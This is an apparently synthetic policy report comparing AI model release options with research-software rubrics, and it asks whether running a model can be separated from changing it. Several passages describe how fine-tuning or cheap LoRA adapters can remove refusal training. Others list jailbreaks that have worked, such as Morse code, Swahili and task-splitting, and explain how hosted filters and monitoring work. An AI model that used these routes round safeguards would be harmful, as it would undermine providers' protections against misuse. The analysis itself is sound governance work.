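# Running and Changing AI Models as Separate Levels of Release: A Comparison with Research-Software Rubrics

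## What it takes to run a model and what it takes to change one

A company that has trained an AI model can let other people use it in several ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or publish the model's files for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. There are also arrangements in between. People argue about all of these because a model that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone who means harm. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove the refusals, so it matters who can do that training.

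People who grade research software use rubrics to check separately whether others can run a program and whether they can change it. It would be attractive to split AI releases the same way, letting people run a new model first and change it later or not at all. Whether this could work depends on what running and changing a model physically involve.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. No programmer writes the weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples until the model's outputs resemble the examples. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that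 developing such a system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights contain nearly everything this spending produces.

Running a finished model is called inference. The program splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying a list x by a grid of weights W (a matrix) to get a result, Wx, which the program passes on. After the last layer, the program has a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one, so a long answer can take thousands of rounds. Inference doesn't change the weights, no matter how many prompts the model processes.

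Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on new data, for instance a large collection of X-ray images for a model that is to help radiologists. In the simplest kind, someone collects prompts and the answers they want the model to give. The training program runs the model on a prompt and calculates how probable the model made each token of the desired answer. For every weight, it then calculates which direction of small change would make that answer more probable. These directions form the gradient. The program adjusts the weights slightly, moves to the next example and repeats. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as the original weights plus a change that contains one number for every original weight. The new file has the same size and shape as the old one, and the same short program runs it.

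### Source code, compiled programs and models

Ordinary software comes in two forms. A programmer writes source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. The translation discards most of what helps a person follow the program, such as comments and the names of variables and functions. Anyone with the compiled program can run it, but changing it is slow. People do take compiled programs apart and patch them, usually to remove a copy-protection check or to cheat at a game, but for any substantial change a programmer wants the source. A software company can therefore sell the compiled program and keep the source to itself, so that customers can run the program but, for most purposes, can't change it.

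Unlike compiled software, which has separate source code and executable files, a model is run and changed using the same weights. These are at least as hard to read as a compiled program, and nobody changes a model's behaviour by editing billions of numbers by hand. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using examples, so it doesn't require understanding what any particular weight does. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a few lines of code that download the model and load it into memory. A user with enough hardware can then prompt it or start training it.

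A model's training data and the code that processed it are arguably its source code, and most developers withhold them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them, so it calls releases that leave them out "open-weight" rather than "open source". But someone who wants to change an existing model, for example so that it drafts legal letters in Welsh or stops refusing requests, does not need the original trillions of examples, because the weights already contain what the model got from them.

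### The cost of each

If the same file is used both to run a model and to change it, the hardware required may still distinguish the two uses. Changing a model takes more hardware than running it, and the difference is easiest to see in memory.

Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB just to hold the weights for running. Training needs memory for more than those weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises the memory for a common set-up that uses Adam as its optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. The program also keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, because many small adjustments would otherwise be lost to rounding.

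| Held in memory during full training | Bytes per parameter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The 16-byte count is still a standard convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it throughout. Two chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold the model for running, while full training needs at least fourteen. Both figures are minimums. Running a model takes some working memory on top of the weights, and training takes more because the program must keep each layer's intermediate results until it has computed the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion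 parameters and is small by present standards. Its weights fill 3 GB and the full training set-up at least 24 GB. The intermediate results could add about 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the program recomputed most of them instead of storing them.

Compression widens the gap between what it takes to run a model and what it takes to train it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the download size as about 1.56 TB. That is far less than 2 bytes per parameter because Moonshot AI stores the weights at about 4 bits each. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training would take about 45 TB, nearly 29 times the download size.

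Almost no individual has the hardware even to run K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need a different selection, so all 2.8 trillion must be available. By 爱范儿's rough calculation, just fitting the weights in memory would take 25 Mac mini computers with 64 GB each. Moonshot AI recommends a cluster of 64 or more specialised chips.

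None of this prevents people from changing a model. The memory doesn't have to be in one machine. Rajbhandari and colleagues presented a method for splitting the 16 bytes per parameter across many chips, so that 1,024 of them could hold a trillion-parameter model during training, at about 16 GB each. Anyone who can rent two chips can rent fourteen for a while, and there is also a cheaper way to change a model.

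### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that someone trains instead of the full model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains only two added matrices, a tall, thin one called B and a short, wide one called A. The adapted model then uses W + BA in place of W. The product BA is the same size as W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers.

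Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67.1 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so each holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. Together they hold 262,144, or 0.39% of the original. The low rank limits which corrections BA can represent, because each of its 8,192 rows has to be a weighted sum of the same 16 rows in A. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly makes changes of this simple kind, and in their tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and training begins from the original model.

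This greatly reduces the memory needed for training. If the 0.39% held across the whole 70-billion-parameter model, there would be about 273 million numbers to train, which would take 4.4 GB at 16 bytes each. The ordinary weights would take another 140 GB, but they need no gradients or running averages because they aren't adjusted. The total would be roughly 144 GB, not counting intermediate results, compared with 140 GB for running the model and 1,120 GB for training all of it.

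Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs a set-up only slightly larger than the one for running it. LoRA saves less computation than memory because every example must still pass through the whole model. It uses about 67% of the computation that full fine-tuning needs, according to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*.

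Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if the adapter covered all the layers. Adapting only the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, worked noticeably worse, though Hu and colleagues had done it that way. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter had room for. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem and the training program rewards success, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that such training carries very little information. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts at each, marked right or wrong, come to 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters.

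An adapter works poorly for adding a new body of knowledge to a model but very well for changing how the model behaves. Removing refusals seems to be a change in behavior, and Özcan and colleagues describe fine-tuning around a model's safeguards as taking minimal cost and effort.

Adapters are also easy to share. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new version from 350 GB to 35 MB, using rank 4 and adapting only two matrices in each layer. A hundred versions take about 354 GB, including the original model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 TB. The user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W, in which case the model runs as fast as before.

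### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are, in Bengio and colleagues' phrase, "baked into the model parameters". The most familiar is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. Developers also attack their own models with trick prompts and train them on the prompts that worked. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

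Other safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's computers. Filters check each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. The provider also monitors customers' activity for signs of misuse and can close the account of anyone it catches. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse, though they require extra computation and some attacks get past them.

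Fine-tuning affects these two groups differently. Refusal training is itself fine-tuning, and any later fine-tuning changes the same weights. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else. A filter is a separate program, so training the model doesn't alter it. But the filter isn't in the download, so anyone who runs the weights on their own machine does so without the provider's filters, monitoring or account bans. The provider also can't take the weights back.

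### Runnable and modifiable access

The rest of this report uses two terms that are not established in the field. Runnable access is the ability to give a model inputs and get its outputs, wherever the model is hosted. Modifiable access is the ability to change a model's behavior by altering its weights, directly or through a service.

The second definition excludes several things that people might loosely call changing a model. A prompt can transform a model's answers, but the weights stay the same and the effect ends with the conversation. The same is true of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks that have worked, according to Bengio and colleagues, include putting the request in Morse code or Swahili and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A jailbreak needs only runnable access, so withholding modifiable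 access would not prevent all misuse. Distillation is harder to classify. Someone collects a model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them, which can pass on a good part of the first model's ability even when its weights are secret. The first model doesn't change, so distillation also counts as runnable access, but it produces a second model that its owner can modify at will.

The question is whether a developer can let people run a model before, or without, letting them modify it, in a way that holds up against someone trying to get around the restriction. Hardware requirements alone won't keep the two separate, because someone with enough hardware to run a model has nearly enough to modify it by training an adapter.

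## How research-software rubrics grade running and changing code

Scientists mostly see it as a nuisance when colleagues can run a program but can't change it. They want others to be able to run their code to check results and change it to build on the work. Several groups have listed what an author must do to make each possible.

### The FAIR4RS definition of reusable software

Under the FAIR principles of 2016, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles fit software imperfectly, because software runs, depends on other software and keeps changing. A working group of about 250 people adapted them for software, and Chue Hong, Katz and colleagues (2022) published the result as *FAIR Principles for Research Software (FAIR4RS Principles)*.

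Under the last principle, software should be both usable, meaning that it "can be executed", and reusable, meaning that it "can be understood, modified, built upon, or incorporated into other software". Usable corresponds to runnable access. Reusable includes modifiable access, as well as understanding a program and building it into another one. Chue Hong and colleagues ask only that software be "executable in principle", with no guarantee that it will run on any particular computer.

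Recipients may be able to run software without being able to change it, or the reverse, depending on the form in which the owner provides it. They may be free to modify a program's source code but unable to run it because they lack the specialist infrastructure it needs. If an owner distributes a library (a collection of functions for other programs to call) only in compiled form, people can build on it but can't easily modify it. Chue Hong and colleagues also accept software as a service, where the program stays on the owner's server, and note that an owner may be unwilling to deliver it any other way. Software can be FAIR without being open, since the owner can require a login or payment as long as the conditions are clear.

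The numbered requirements under the definition don't keep its distinction between running and changing software. The requirements are descriptive labels, a clear licence, a record of the software's origins, references to the other software it needs, and respect for the standards of the field. Most of these help a person who wants to run the program as much as one who wants to change it. The requirements also have no grades, so an author who needs grades has to use a rubric.

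### The five levels of The Turing Way

The Turing Way, a free online handbook on reproducible research, describes five levels of software that differ in what a later user can vary: repeatable, re-runnable, portable, extendable and modifiable. The levels come from Juliana Freire and Fernando Chirigati's 2018 paper *Provenance and the Different Flavors of Reproducibility*.

Freire and Chirigati start from a formal definition of reproducibility, which Braganholo gives in the lecture slides *Reproducibility*. An experiment is a sequence of steps S that someone carries out in an environment E (the hardware and operating system) on data D. Another person later carries out steps S′ in environment E′ on data D′, and the experiment is reproducible if the two results are consistent. The results should be identical when S′ = S, E′ = E and D′ = D, but need only be similar when any of the three differs.

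For software, S is essentially the program. A repeatable program gives the same results when nothing changes. A re-runnable one also works with new data or parameters, and a portable one works on a different computer or operating system. Only the last two levels involve new code. Others can integrate an extendable program with their own software, and they can change part of the implementation of a modifiable one.

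The Turing Way has a checklist for each level. Documentation appears on all five, so the table leaves it out.

| Level | What a later user can vary | Checklist, apart from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Nothing | A place to find the code; a way to find the exact version; the same sequence of steps; a set-up that needs no human help; a licence; citation details; the data |
| Re-runnable | Data and parameters | Modular code without fixed values or file paths; tests with different inputs; a package or toolbox |
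| Portable | Hardware, operating system, installed software | A way to recreate the original environment |
| Extendable | The software around the program | Nothing more |
| Modifiable | Part of the program | Code that people can read; comments |

Higher levels require more documentation. At the repeatable level, the documentation covers what the software does, how to use it, and which options it has, with examples. A portable program also needs installation instructions that list the hardware and other software it requires and the operating systems on which the author tested it.

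An example in Braganholo's slides, from a 2018 paper by Benureau and Rougier, illustrates why portability needs its own level. A short Python program simulates a walker who takes ten random steps to the left or right. The program fixes the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so the walk should be the same every time. With the same code and seed, the walker finishes at −2 in Python 3.2 and at 0 in Python 3.3, because Python's random generator changed between the two versions.

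The same example shows that whether a request counts as running or changing software can depend on which options the author provided. Even an improved version, which saves details of its environment, sets the seed and the number of steps inside the code, so a user who wants a walk of a thousand steps has to edit the program. If the number of steps were a parameter, the same user could run it without editing.

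The three levels that leave the program unchanged have 14 checklist entries, counting documentation each time it appears, while extendable and modifiable have four. The Turing Way's *Detailed Recommendations for Code Reuse* puts those two levels under one heading. The short list is a little misleading because items from lower levels also help people change code. One module of a modular program is easier to alter than a single long script, and a record of earlier versions lets a programmer go back when a change fails.

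The position of the licence matters more for staging access. The Turing Way puts it at the repeatable level, the lowest, where "you might not even need to be able to open the code". Yet the handbook already advises a licence that allows reuse, preferably a permissive one. An author who follows this advice has therefore permitted modification from the lowest level, and the later items only make it easier. A messy script with such a licence is legal to change, though unpleasant to work on. The levels record how much work the author has done for each kind of user, not what the author permits. They also aren't a strict sequence, since The Turing Way tells readers to skip whatever doesn't suit their software.

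### CODE: four blocks, and none for changing the program

In *CODE beyond FAIR*, Di Cosmo, Granger and colleagues (2026) offer a different rubric, developed over three years of discussion among ten researchers in France. They agree that people need to find software but think running it and working on it together are just as important. They also doubt that FAIR4RS suits scientists who depend on closed programs. Under FAIR4RS, for instance, software should use the data formats of its field, but a scientist can't impose a format on a program that only its owner can change. Sometimes the field adapts to the program instead, as when biologists changed some standard human gene names to avoid problems with spreadsheet programs.

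The rubric has four blocks of four recommendations, whose initials spell CODE.

| Block | Recommendations | What helps someone change the code |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Publish; archive; add a licence; identify authors and copyright holders | Source code to edit, and permission to edit it |
| Document | Choose meaningful names; comment the code; provide examples; document the programming interface | Names and comments that explain the code |
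| Execute | List dependencies; provide an environment; write tests; include real use cases | Tests that expose a faulty change, and examples to adapt |
| Collaborate | Respond to problems and requests; explain whether and how to contribute; state the limits of support; build a community | A way to get a change into the shared version |

One of the four blocks, Execute, is devoted to running a program, but someone who wants to know whether they can change the program has to look in all four.

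Permission comes from the licence, in the Open block. Di Cosmo and colleagues point out that without one, the owner keeps exclusive rights and nobody else may legally use the software, even if the owner would have been happy to share it. They recommend an open-source licence, which allows both running and changing. Publishing and archiving supply the source code. Most programmers publish on sites called forges, such as GitHub, but forges can close. When Gitorious closed in 2015 and Google Code in 2016, more than 1.4 million projects became unreachable. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive founded in 2016, keeps copies of such projects with their full history.

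Understanding comes from the Document block, which covers good names and comments for people who read the code, and documentation of the programming interface (the functions and commands that other programs can call) for people who never open it. A programmer who finds a square root, for example, may need a comment explaining why the number underneath can never be negative, and could easily break that condition without one. Di Cosmo and colleagues describe the move from commented code to a documented interface as a major one. Users of a commented script adapt it by modifying it, while users of a finished package expect the documentation to tell them everything. In research software, changing the code can thus come before running it, because early users have to edit a rough script to get anything out of it, while later users can leave the code alone.

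The Execute block mainly protects against problems with dependencies, the other software a program needs. If the author doesn't list them, rebuilding the right environment can take prohibitively long. A wrong environment can also produce incorrect results without any visible error. Di Cosmo and colleagues cite a chemistry script that did this on some operating systems. Tests, which compare the program's output with known correct results, help users detect such errors and help developers notice when a change has broken something. The real use cases are examples that users can study and modify.

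The contribution policy, in the Collaborate block, concerns a different kind of change, one made to the shared version of the software. Developers use it to tell outsiders whether they will accept improvements, which they have to review and then maintain. Even if they accept none, someone with an open-source licence can still alter a private copy. Di Cosmo and colleagues don't expect every project to reach this stage, only that developers be clear about what help they will give and accept.

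### Container images and build recipes

CODE separates running a program from changing it most clearly when it covers the program's environment. An author can provide a container image, a large file that packages the program with the libraries and system files it needs. Docker and Apptainer are common tools for making and running these images. The author can also write a recipe for Guix or Nix, which build an environment from a text description.

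Di Cosmo and colleagues note that people can use an image as it is but can't easily modify it. A recipe is a small text file that is easy to archive, and a user who wants to try a newer version of a library can edit it and rebuild. Di Cosmo and colleagues consider recipes the best solution technically. But images and recipes both take skills that many researchers lack, so the paper treats providing either one as optional for now.

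A container image makes a program inconvenient to change but doesn't prevent changes. A user with some experience can start the container, alter files inside it and save the result as a new image. If the image includes the program's source code, the user can edit that too. The author chose the format to make the program easy to run, and the difficulty of changing it is a side effect.

### The ACM badges

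A program's author can fill in the Turing Way and CODE checklists alone. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, has a scheme in which other people try the software. Some computer science conferences began reviewing the software behind papers in 2011, and ACM later standardised the criteria. *Artifact Review and Badging* (ACM, 2020) calls the reviewed items artifacts, which can be programs, scripts or data that the researchers made or used for a study.

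Three of the badges relate to running and changing code. "Available" means the artifact is in a permanent public archive. "Functional" means reviewers found it documented, complete, relevant to the paper and in working order. "Reusable" requires everything in "Functional", plus documentation and structure good enough for others to use the artifact for new purposes.

ACM treats availability as independent of the other two. ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software, says that an available artifact need not work and may even contradict part of the paper. A functional artifact need not be public, as long as the reviewers can get it. In its 2025 review, POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, let authors submit proprietary programs in compiled form and told reviewers to keep no part of an artifact afterwards. This gave a few selected people temporary permission to run software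 that the public might never see. POPL relied on the reviewers' honesty, since they had the files on their own computers.

The "Reusable" badge, which is associated with changing a program, builds on "Functional", so the program has to run first. POPL asks reviewers whether they can modify the artifact to solve problems that aren't in the paper, and expects an open-source licence. But it also counts installation instructions, compatibility with different platforms and the ease of trying new examples. In The Turing Way's terms, these belong to portable and re-runnable software, which people can use without changing it. cTuning (2020), a group that organises such reviews, asked about new platforms, data sets and compilers in one question and called ACM's criteria for this badge "quite vague". The badge therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer altered the program or only gave it new input.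 Zilberman and Moore, in *Thoughts about Artifact Badging*, object that the focus on reusability may miss limitations in how researchers designed, built or evaluated an artifact.

The scheme's strength is that reviewers run the software. POPL planned for about 30 reviewers, mostly senior graduate students and postdocs, with two or three artifacts each. They first install each artifact and check that it starts, which should take about half an hour, and then spend up to a few hours checking the paper's claims. This is a lot to ask of volunteers for every program scientists publish, and a checklist that software could fill in automatically would take much less work.

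### Whether a checklist predicts that code runs

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *ReproScore*, built such an automatic checklist and compared it with what happened when people's code ran. They cite studies in which fewer than one in four Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) ran again without error, and only 26% of computational articles in the journal *Science* were reproducible.

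Their program examines a project's repository (its folder of code and documents) without running any of the files. It checks 26 features in five categories and combines them into a readiness score from 0 to 100. The description of the environment counts for 30% of the score, data access for 25%, documentation for 20%, portability for 15%, and signs of reproducible practice, such as fixed random seeds, for 10%. Many of the features resemble items in CODE: a list of dependencies, a container, examples, comments, tests, and a licence. A separate outcome score covers what happens when someone runs the code.

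To test the readiness score, Samuel and colleagues sampled 430 repositories of Python notebooks from a collection whose creators had already tried to run the notebooks. They could score 423, which fell into five groups of 84 or 85. One group had run successfully, and each of the other four had failed for a different reason: conflicting dependencies, a missing module, missing data or an error in the code.

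The readiness score barely distinguished working repositories from broken ones. A randomly chosen working repository had a 53.6% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen broken one (AUC 0.536, 95% CI 0.471 to 0.602), compared with 50% for guessing. The best of 126 combinations of weights reached an AUC of only 0.581. None of the 26 features had a statistically significant association with success after Samuel and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. One repository with a score of 54 failed during installation, while another with a score of 14 ran.

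The environment category helps to explain this. Repositories that failed because of conflicting dependencies had the highest average score in this category, 22.8 out of 100. Successful ones averaged 10.3, and those with missing modules or data about 5. The checklist gives credit for listing the exact version of every library, without a test of whether those versions are compatible. A program with no such list gets no credit, though it may still run because the right libraries happen to be present.

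Samuel and colleagues present the score as a way to diagnose what is wrong with a repository, and it is more useful for that. The environment scores differed strongly between the five groups. If a repository with a high environment score fails, the likely cause is a version conflict, while a low score suggests that the author left something out.

The result doesn't show that careful preparation is useless, because most of the repositories were poorly prepared. They all held Python notebooks from biomedical publications, and average readiness scores in the four failing groups ranged from 6.4 to 26.8 out of 100. The sample therefore provides little evidence about projects that complete nearly the whole checklist. Samuel and colleagues also didn't test the Turing Way or CODE lists themselves. The finding is still a reason to run a program rather than accept a completed checklist as proof that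 it runs.

There is even less evidence about changing code. *ReproScore* measures whether programs ran, and nobody in the study tried to modify one. It is reasonable to guess that readable names and comments lead to more successful modifications, but this data can't test that.

### What the levels are for

Di Cosmo and colleagues give four reasons for introducing their recommendations gradually. Very strict demands can put people off before they start. Many scientists who write software have no formal training in it. Universities and funders give little recognition for the work, so it is hard to insist on high standards. They give the example of ehtim, a program that contributed to the first image of a black hole in 2019 while its developers were failing to get money to maintain it. Finally, practice varies widely between disciplines and countries, and a gradual scheme gives everyone time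 to catch up.

All four reasons concern the people who write the software. A project stops at a low level because its author lacks time, skill or interest. The early steps are manageable for a biologist with an untidy script, and Di Cosmo and colleagues want that biologist to share and archive the script before anyone asks for more. They also make demands of institutions, funders, libraries and publishers, since they don't think scientists should have to support maintenance alone.

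There is also a scientific reason to put running code before changing it, because scientists need to run the code to check a published finding, while changing it helps with later work. Benureau and Rougier, whose random walk appears in Braganholo's slides, have their own scale, which defines a reusable program as one that people can easily use and modify. They consider this less indispensable than being able to run the program again and get the same result.

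None of these levels is meant to protect third parties from the person who receives the software. When danger does come up, it is usually danger to the recipient. POPL, for example, asks authors to flag artifacts that perform malicious operations by design, so that reviewers can take precautions before running them. It also recommends virtual machines, partly because they protect the reviewer's computer.

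CODE allows for secrecy outside its tiers. Di Cosmo and colleagues want funders to require open-source licences by default, with limited exceptions for security, confidentiality and some industrial collaborations. An owner who relies on such an exception can, for a protective reason, release only the compiled program, which people can run but not change.

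## The release options for AI models and what each lets a recipient do

Hosting a model is the usual counterpart, for AI developers, to releasing only a compiled program. Several researchers have ranked hosting and its alternatives on scales from complete secrecy to publishing everything.

### Scales of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face looked at AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and described six levels of access. Later scales build on hers. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. A gradual or staged release opens a system over a planned period, which leaves time for research into possible harms. Hosted access means using the model through a website or app, while API access lets customers' own programs send it requests. A downloadable model comes with its weights but without some other components, such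 as the training data. A fully open release includes everything, as with BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than a thousand researchers built.

Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it describes a schedule rather than what people can do at a given moment. A developer can stage a release by moving through the other levels, or by publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

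*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) extended the scale to seven levels, from 0 (fully closed) to 6 (everything public). Zoë Brammer, at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, developed it with a working group and drew on a survey and interviews with people from AI labs, government and universities. At level 1, developers publish a technical paper about a model but not the model itself. Brammer splits API access into two levels. A query API returns only the model's outputs, while a modular API also gives researchers some information about the model's components or training, with controls that stop them from modifying or fine-tuning it. Downloads are also split into two levels, with gated downloads requiring users to apply or register and non-gated downloads open to anyone.

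Brammer rates six kinds of risk at each level, relying on the working group's judgement where there was little evidence. The risk of malicious use grows as access increases, but some other risks don't follow the order of the levels. One is the risk that competition will make developers cut corners on safety. Brammer rates it medium when a developer publishes a paper but low for a query API, even though the API is one level more open, because competitors can learn more from a detailed paper than from a model's answers.

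*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), written by a group led from the Linux Foundation, takes an approach closer to the research-software rubrics. It lists 17 components of a model release and sorts them into three classes. To reach a class, a developer must publish every component that class requires under a suitable open licence. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture (the code that defines its structure), final weights and documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper and weights saved earlier in training.

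White and colleagues write that Class III, their lowest class, includes everything people need to "study, modify, redistribute, and build upon a model", so a developer must permit modification even to reach it. The code for running the model isn't required until Class II. A model that people can only use through a website gets no class. White and colleagues are grading completeness, meaning how much of the work other people can check and reproduce. Their order would be odd for a developer worried about misuse. The Turing Way, like White and colleagues, puts the licence at its lowest level.

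The scales grade BLOOM differently because they differ on whether its licence should affect the grade, not on what people can download. Solaiman and Brammer both call it fully open because all its components are available. White and colleagues don't count it as open, because its licence restricts what people may use it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts models with such licences just below fully open and gives BLOOM as the example.

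### Structured access and hosted use

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for hosting a model rather than publishing it. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Similarly, some biological laboratories synthesize DNA to order without giving customers the machine, and they have to screen the orders.

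Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version of it. The two groups correspond closely to limits on runnable and modifiable access, though Shevlane doesn't grade releases on either.

Microsoft researchers published a chatbot model called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text from it, because they thought its answers might be offensive. Shevlane points out that people determined to use the chatbot could find substitute code online, while everyone else got nothing they could use.

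A provider that hosts a model can intervene at several points. Customers first need an account, which the provider can refuse on grounds such as age or country. For GPT-3, OpenAI also considered what each developer wanted to build. It regarded some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe and banned others, such as spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

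The provider's server then identifies the account behind each request and checks that the account hasn't exceeded its rate limit. One common method gives every account an allowance that shrinks with each request and refills at a fixed rate. With an allowance of 60 that refills by one a second, a customer could send 60 requests at once but then only one a second. Next, a filter examines the prompt. If it finds something forbidden, the customer gets a blank or prewritten reply.

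A prompt that passes the first filter goes to the model, sometimes with added text. Shevlane describes a maths chatbot whose builder puts a few sample questions and answers before the user's question. One sample shows a question about politics being refused, which the builder hopes will lead the model to decline other off-topic questions. The model runs on the provider's hardware, and a second filter may check the reply before the customer sees it.

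The provider can also log requests. If it finds misuse in the logs, it can block the customer, tighten the rules for everyone, or withdraw a capability that has turned out to be dangerous.

The controls have weaknesses even when the provider keeps the model. Someone has to decide what a filter should block. Solaiman notes that the filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mainly blocked sexual images, not violent ones. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add that the keys that identify customers can be stolen, and that a filter that blocks too many harmless requests discourages users.

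Hosting also leaves the developer in charge of who may use the model and for what. Shevlane takes this criticism seriously but thinks governments could regulate those decisions, or developers could hand them to an outside body. Publishing the model wouldn't necessarily give the public more control over it, because each user could do as they liked with it but would gain no say in what others did.

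### What each option allows

The scales divide the options at different points, but six arrangements cover most of what developers offer. In the table, "revoking" means ending access people already have.

| Option | Run | Change | Inspect | Redistribute | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Yes, by hand, within the provider's limits | No | Outputs only | No | Yes |
| API | Yes, from the user's own programs | No | Outputs, sometimes with the scores behind them | No, but users can build applications on it | Yes |
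| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including the customer's own version | Yes, with the data and methods the provider accepts | Outputs and a few measurements from training | No | Yes, including the customer's version |
| Gated download | Yes, on owned or rented hardware | Yes | Weights | Possible, though the terms may forbid it | Future downloads only |
| Open weights | Yes, on owned or rented hardware | Yes | Weights | Yes, within the licence | No |
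| Open weights with data and code | Yes, on owned or rented hardware | Yes, including retraining from scratch | Weights, training data and code | Yes, within the licence | No |

A gated download differs less from an ungated one than its separate row implies. Users often only have to agree to share their username and email address to get a gated model on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), though some models require more. Approved users can also pass the files on. Brammer recounts that Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and that the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. Solaiman still considers gating an unreliable but worthwhile barrier.

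Every option in the table lets people run the model. The biggest increase in what recipients can do comes between hosted fine-tuning, where the provider keeps the weights, and any kind of download, which lets people change the model freely, study its internals and pass it on. None of the six options supplies weights that people can run but not change.

### Running and changing on a single scale

Solaiman and Brammer rank the options by openness, and White and colleagues rank them by completeness. None of them grades running a model separately from changing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, sorts such frameworks by whether they treat openness as a matter of degree or as a yes-or-no question. Either kind of framework can lack separate grades for running and changing a model.

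Hosted fine-tuning is the hardest option to place because it lets customers change a model without receiving it. Solaiman treats it as an optional part of API access, so two providers at the same level may differ on whether customers can change the model. It has no obvious place on Brammer's scale, where the modular API excludes fine-tuning and the next level up lets recipients download the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it its own level below open weights, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example. This is clearer, but it still puts running and changing a model on a single scale.

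Scales for specialists have the same limitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades outside evaluators' access by depth. The levels run from black-box access (seeing only inputs and outputs) through grey-box to white-box access (studying the model's internals).

There are partial exceptions. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025), a classification of online platforms that offer AI models, has a separate category for whether customers can adjust what they get. It includes commercial vendors whose licences, like those for ordinary software, bar customers from altering or reverse-engineering the finished model. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* points out that developers can open each component separately. For instance, they can publish the code for running a model but keep its weights closed,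 in which case outsiders still can't run the model.

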